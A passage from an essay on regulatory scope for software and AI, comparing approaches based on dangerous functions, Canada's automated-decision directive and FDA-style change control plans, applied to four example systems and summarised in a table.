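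Whether the law covered the furnace controller would depend on the rest of the factory. If a separate sensor and valve reliably cut off the fuel before the furnace gets too hot, a bad setting may only spoil a batch of metal. Without that safeguard, the same setting could cause an explosion. A wall thermostat would normally fall outside the law, though a heating failure in winter could kill a frail person who lives alone. Legislators would have to decide how likely and how direct the harm must be for the law to apply. Engineers already make similar judgements when they assign safety integrity levels.

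This approach duplicates work, because many sectors already regulate dangerous functions. A general law would be most useful if it added only what those sectors lack, such as longer records of ordinary operation. The approach would also do nothing about software that unfairly rejects job applicants or benefit claims, because those errors do not usually threaten anyone's physical safety.

### Automated decisions

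Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is aimed at decisions of that kind. It applies to federal departments that use automated systems in administrative decisions about people, for example about benefits or visas. It covers technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement, including hand-written rules as well as regression and neural networks. A department must complete a questionnaire about the system's likely effects, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

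Neither inference nor adaptation affects whether the directive covers a system. If a federal department used Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards to decide who should receive a loan, both would have the same status. But the directive would cover none of the four test systems, because a brake controller or a thermostat does not make administrative decisions.

A wider version could use a definition that Schuett takes from EU data protection advisers: the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement. This would cover the thermostat, stability control and the furnace controller. It would also cover the pedestrian detector if the detector can trigger the brakes. Perhaps it would not cover a detector that only warns the driver, even though the driver may come to rely on the warning.

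Schuett also describes a narrower category, decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, which would probably exclude the thermostat. For the other machines, a court would have to decide which physical effects are significant, and the answer would depend largely on whether a failure could hurt someone. For machinery, a law about dangerous functions would address that danger more directly.

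### Extra duties when a system changes

A law can also cover systems broadly and use adaptation to decide when they need further checks, as the FDA does for medical devices. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally needs the agency's permission again. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

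Under FDA guidance, the plan for an AI-enabled device should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays and plans to retrain it every three months with images from new scanners. The plan might allow a new version only if it finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fresh set of images and raises no more false alarms than the version in use. If the new version fails, hospitals keep the old one. The test needs fresh images because developers who reuse the same set may choose a version that suits those images by chance.

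Congress wrote the provision for medical devices in general, so a manufacturer can also use a plan for hand-written software. The guidance on AI covers changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that developers make. A manufacturer that replaced a self-adjusting model with weekly frozen versions would therefore still need permission or a plan.

The AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change does not require a new assessment. Both laws give manufacturers a reason to set limits on adaptation before sale, as the designers of the heating controller did when they capped its gain at 4.

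If a general law applied this approach to the four test systems, the thermostat and stability control would be subject only to basic duties. The furnace controller would need a plan for its self-adjustments. The pedestrian detector would be subject to basic duties while it remained unchanged, and would need a plan or a new check if the carmaker retrained it.

A change control plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresees. Someone must also approve the plan, which is straightforward for the FDA because it already authorises many devices before sale. NHTSA does not approve cars in advance, so a US version for cars would need a different method of enforcement. A general law would still need a sensible scope for its basic duties. The FDA can begin with medical devices, which US law defines mainly by their purpose, but a law that began with all software would impose some duties even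 on thermostat makers.

| Test system | Liability for all software | Dangerous functions | Canada's automated decisions | Extra duties for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | Covered | Normally not covered | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Electronic stability control | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Self-tuning industrial controller | Covered | Covered, unless a separate safeguard prevents harm | Not covered | Extra duties |
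| Frozen pedestrian detector | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Basic duties until someone retrains it |

Only the dangerous-functions approach covers stability control while normally excluding the thermostat. No reading of "adaptive" could do both. The dangerous-functions approach does not single out the furnace controller, which needs repeated checks because it changes itself, but legislators could add a change control rule to require them.
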